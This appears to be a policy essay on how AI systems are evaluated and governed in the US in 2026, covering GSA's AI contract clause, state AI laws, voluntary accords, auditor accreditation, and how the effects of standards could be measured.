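GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause goes into new solicitations, and that purchasing officers may add it to older solicitations and existing contracts. GSA plans to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual purchasing rules that lasts until the agency withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment. *‘Hallelujah’*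 (Will, 2026) reports that sellers who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

### What happens to a chatbot that fails

Suppose an agency pays $2 million for Heron, a chatbot that answers its staff's questions about travel rules. Heron's seller built it on another company's model. The agency has its own set of 400 test questions, and Heron gets 90% of them right in the first month. In the fourth month, the model's developer releases an update, and Heron's score falls to 82%.

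The drop from 90% to 82% is unlikely to be luck, because the standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/400 + 0.82 × 0.18/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The seller has to tell the agency within seven calendar days about a material change that materially degrades performance, but it may not know about the change. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such a seller depends on the model's developer for information about updates and incidents, but is still responsible for meeting the clause.

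The agency can stop using Heron that afternoon. It doesn't need to show that Heron fell below a pass mark, because published accounts of the clause don't mention one. Under the final wording, it also doesn't have to resume using Heron once the seller fixes the problem.

Ending the contract for cause is harder, because the agency has to show that the seller broke a term. For accuracy, the term requires only "reasonable efforts", and a score of 82% doesn't prove that the seller's efforts were unreasonable. The seller could produce records of the tests it ran before each update. NIST's guidance could also become relevant here, even if the clause doesn't name NIST AI 800-2. The seller could argue that it followed the government's own advice on benchmarks, or the agency could ask why it didn't.

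If the agency wins that argument, the seller owes the reasonable cost of removing Heron, up to 25% of the value of the order. If removal cost $700,000, the seller would pay $500,000 and the agency the other $200,000. The suspension would be the bigger threat to most sellers, because it comes sooner and other agencies may hear about it.

The government does the testing, using a criterion it chooses and might not reveal, and a seller that fails can lose the government's business. This is the strongest duty connected with AI testing in current federal purchasing, and its method is the least public.

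### The agreement on USAi

GSA could get that method from the Center. On March 18, 2026, twelve days after the first draft of the clause, the two announced an agreement on evaluations for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can test and compare AI models. Smith (2026) reports in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that the Center would contribute ways to measure security, reliability and fitness for an agency's particular work. It would also help write guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and develop tools for measuring them afterwards.

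The announcement didn't mention the clause, and it is unconfirmed whether the Center's methods will be used in the tests the clause allows. FedScoop asked GSA what the rubric would look like and whether the results would be public, but got no answer. It was also unclear whether the evaluations would cover ideological bias.

If GSA uses the same methods for both, the Center's advice will affect sellers without appearing in any contract. That might produce better tests than GSA would write alone, but sellers would have more trouble objecting to an evaluators' internal checklist than to a contract term they can read. Publishing the methods and keeping only the questions secret would solve most of this problem.

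### State laws that name NIST

Texas gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's advice. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to, for example, encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It also has a defence if it finds the violation through red-teaming, and that provision does not mention NIST.

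Under this law, the company does its own testing. The standard for that testing is the Profile, which lets the company decide how much to test and what counts as passing. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't.

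The defence probably matters little in practice, though it would matter more in a law against carelessness. A company that didn't intend the harm hasn't broken the main prohibitions, whether or not it followed the Profile, and a company that did intend it is unlikely to have discovered the violation through an internal review.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law used the AI Risk Management Framework as one benchmark for a company's risk programme and as part of a defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations. Lawmakers postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026, and took up a replacement in 2026. It is unconfirmed whether either reference to the framework is still law, so a company shouldn't rely on the defence without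 checking the current statute.

Because the Texas law refers to the latest version of the Profile, it won't go out of date when NIST improves the Profile, but NIST can also change the terms of a Texas defence without a vote in Texas. The AI Action Plan has already directed NIST to revise the Profile's parent framework, and a matching edit to the Profile would change what a company has to do to be protected from a lawsuit in Texas.

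### Laws on the largest developers

Other states' laws regulate the companies that build the most capable models but don't mention NIST. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must describe how they take account of national and international standards and industry practice, which gives them a reason to discuss NIST's documents but doesn't oblige them to adopt them. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach from January 1, 2027. It adds a duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

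Under both laws, a developer mostly tests itself against a standard it has written. If it promises to red-team every model for help with biological weapons and then skips one, the state can sue. A developer can make compliance easy by promising very little, but the public can read its promises and compare them with those of other companies. The public could not do this with the reports that Biden's order required.

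Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Their effect will depend on what the auditors have to decide. Checking only whether a developer followed its own plan requires access to records and is feasible in 2028. Judging whether the plan was good enough requires deciding how many failed attacks are sufficient, how hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's full capabilities, and how much risk is tolerable. None of NIST's drafts gives a number for any of these, so auditors would have to rely on their own judgment or wait for a standard to be written.

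Two California bills deal with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and limits on auditors taking jobs at companies they had just audited. It is unconfirmed which of these provisions, if any, became law in 2026.

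SB 813 is the bolder and riskier idea. A certificate that protects a developer in court is worth a lot of money, so developers would want to get it from the least demanding certifier. The state would have to watch the certifiers closely, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped they would provide.

### Promises to the President

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

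A broken promise can still have legal consequences, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. A company that told customers it had an external auditor when it had none could face a case over the false statement. A company that quietly withdrew from the accord and stopped making the claim would avoid this problem. The external auditor is the most useful item on the list, but each company presumably chooses and pays its own, and the accord has no penalty for choosing a lenient one.

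Voluntary guidance can also gain legal force through negligence lawsuits, though more slowly. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and lawyers on both sides will look for published advice on what careful developers do. National Law Review expects the ten voluntary practices on AI incidents that federal agencies issued in October 2026 to become a benchmark for reasonable care. But a judge or jury can reject that benchmark, and a developer won't know until after the harm whether its precautions were enough.

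### Whether to make the methods compulsory

The main objection to binding rules is that they would freeze methods that aren't ready. The record since 2024 gives this real support. If a legislature had required agents to resist the hijacking attacks known in January 2025, the agent that the Center tested that month would have done fairly well on paper, while new attacks usually beat it. A law that relied on competition mathematics to measure capability would now be using tests that can't tell the leading models apart. A statute based on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 would have locked in advice on risk thresholds that its authors dropped six months later. (Some of us might have preferred that outcome, but it would have been an accident.)

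All of these examples involve a particular test or number, though. A law can instead require a developer to have its models tested independently, keep records and report the results, while leaving the choice of test to a document that experts revise. These duties don't become outdated when someone invents a new attack.

Contracts are even easier to correct. GSA went from a first draft to a final clause in less than seven months and dropped a ban on foreign components that sellers had found unworkable. It can revise the clause again without Congress, but it can also weaken or withdraw it just as easily.

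The case against voluntary guidance is that developers end up evaluating their own models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Garcia and Siegel Singh, argues that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies or vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because the Center also tests some unreleased models, though only with the developers' agreement. But Garcia and Siegel Singh are right that a developer can usually choose who examines its model and what the public hears about it.

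AI has been compared with cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts, all of which outsiders check. The comparison with cars is more useful than its proponents suggest. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, so they can launch it without waiting for an official inspection. The government then buys some of the cars and tests them, and it can order a recall. GSA's clause works in a similar way for the systems it covers, as it lets the government run surprise tests and stop using a product that performs badly.

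The analogy is weaker on method. A crash test measures forces on a dummy, and decades of accidents have shown which forces kill people. Nobody has comparable evidence about how a score on ExploitBench relates to actual break-ins. Independent testers can make an AI evaluation more honest, but they can't supply that evidence, and an official certificate might persuade people that it exists.

The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. Doubts about the tests are a good reason not to write a passing score into law, but a poor reason to let a developer choose its own evaluator. Weak methods leave more to the evaluator's judgment, so the choice of evaluator matters more.

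### Accredited testers and a clearinghouse

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks whether a laboratory or auditor is competent. NIST already runs a programme that accredits laboratories in other fields. Its assessors look at staff, equipment and records, and often send several laboratories identical samples to see whether they get the same result.

Something like this could work for AI even without a settled procedure. An accreditor might train a model to have ten hidden weaknesses and give it to each applicant for two weeks. Finding eight would show some skill, but finding two would not, however good the team's records were. This suits red-teaming, which is meant to find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than those that arise on their own, so the exercise would be better at excluding bad teams than at certifying good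 ones.

Even competent auditors can have a reason to be lenient when the company they examine also hires them. Suppose two firms audit similar models, and one finds serious problems in 20% of its audits while the other finds them in 5%. Developers who want a clean report will hire the second firm. The first will lose business even if every one of its audits was correct, and after a few years the market may consist mostly of firms like the second.

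The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to break this link by creating a federal clearinghouse. Its proposal combines government oversight of auditing firms, accreditation with minimum standards, funding from fees that AI companies opt into, and a neutral process for assigning each audit. Developers would pay into the system without choosing their auditors, so auditors would not lose clients by being strict.

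Assignment is the best part of the plan. The fee is the weakest, because a company that expects an embarrassing audit can decline to opt in. If only the more careful developers joined, the public would learn less about the others, which give it more reason to worry. A law such as Illinois's or a purchasing rule could fill the gap by accepting only audits from the clearinghouse, but neither does so now.

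Garcia and Siegel Singh propose using supervised private auditors partly because they think federal agencies are losing their independence. They cite two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, and expect more partisan influence over agencies' technical work. The White House's growing control over the Center makes that a fair worry, but the clearinghouse would be federal too. An administration could try to protect a favoured company by pressuring the people who accredit the auditors or those who assign them. Choosing auditors at random from the accredited list, by a method that anyone can check afterwards, would make it harder to interfere in the assignments but wouldn't stop someone from changing the list.

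### Whether standards change anything

All of these proposals assume that a good standard improves what companies do. In January 2026 NIST published a report it had commissioned on how to test this assumption. The report, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. Research on standards of any kind is mostly descriptive, and there is hardly any on standards for emerging technologies. People tend to treat the publication of a standard as the goal. The measures suggested, such as how many regulations cite a standard or how many products are certified, track its use but not whether it makes anyone better off.

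Lane, an emerita professor at New York University, proposes starting with a theory of change. A standard's developers would write down what goes into it, what it should lead others to do and what should improve as a result, preferably before they begin. They would then have to define the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard.

Suppose some companies adopt a standard for protecting AI agents against hijacking. In the following year, their serious incidents fall from 40 to 25 per thousand agents, while those at other companies fall from 50 to 42. If the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, the best estimate of the standard's effect is the difference between the two falls, or 15 − 8 = 7 fewer incidents per thousand agents. Crediting the standard with the whole drop of 15 would overstate its effect, because incidents fell by 8 even where nobody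 used it, perhaps because the underlying models improved. Comparing the groups only in the final year would overstate it more, giving a difference of 17, because the adopters already had 10 fewer incidents per thousand agents before they started.

That condition is hard to meet with a voluntary standard. As Lane points out, firms that take part in developing standards may differ systematically from firms that don't. A company that signs up early probably has a bigger security team and might have improved faster anyway. A product may also draw on several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. A result from banking may not hold in agriculture. A randomised trial would deal with the first of these problems but can be very expensive, while an evaluation that uses existing data can be fairly cheap. Lane cites a federal task force's plan for a national AI research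 facility, which set aside $5 million a year for outside evaluation, a little over 1% of its six-year budget of $2.6 billion.

Lane's proposal covers formal standards from recognised bodies, and nobody has tested it on them yet. The same reasoning applies to NIST's guidelines and to the rules that borrow from them. The effects of Illinois's audits may be hard to measure, even though companies can't choose whether to adopt compulsory rules. The audits will cover developers that sell the same models in every state, so there may be no unaffected group to compare those developers with.

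Researchers have a better chance of measuring the effect of GSA's clause. Solicitations from before October 19, 2026, mostly lack it and later ones include it, so they could compare similar purchases from before and after that date. They would have to watch for purchasing officers who added the clause to older contracts, perhaps because they were already worried about the seller. They would also need data other than the sellers' own reports, because the clause requires sellers to report security incidents within 72 hours, and that requirement alone could make contracts with the clause appear to have more incidents.
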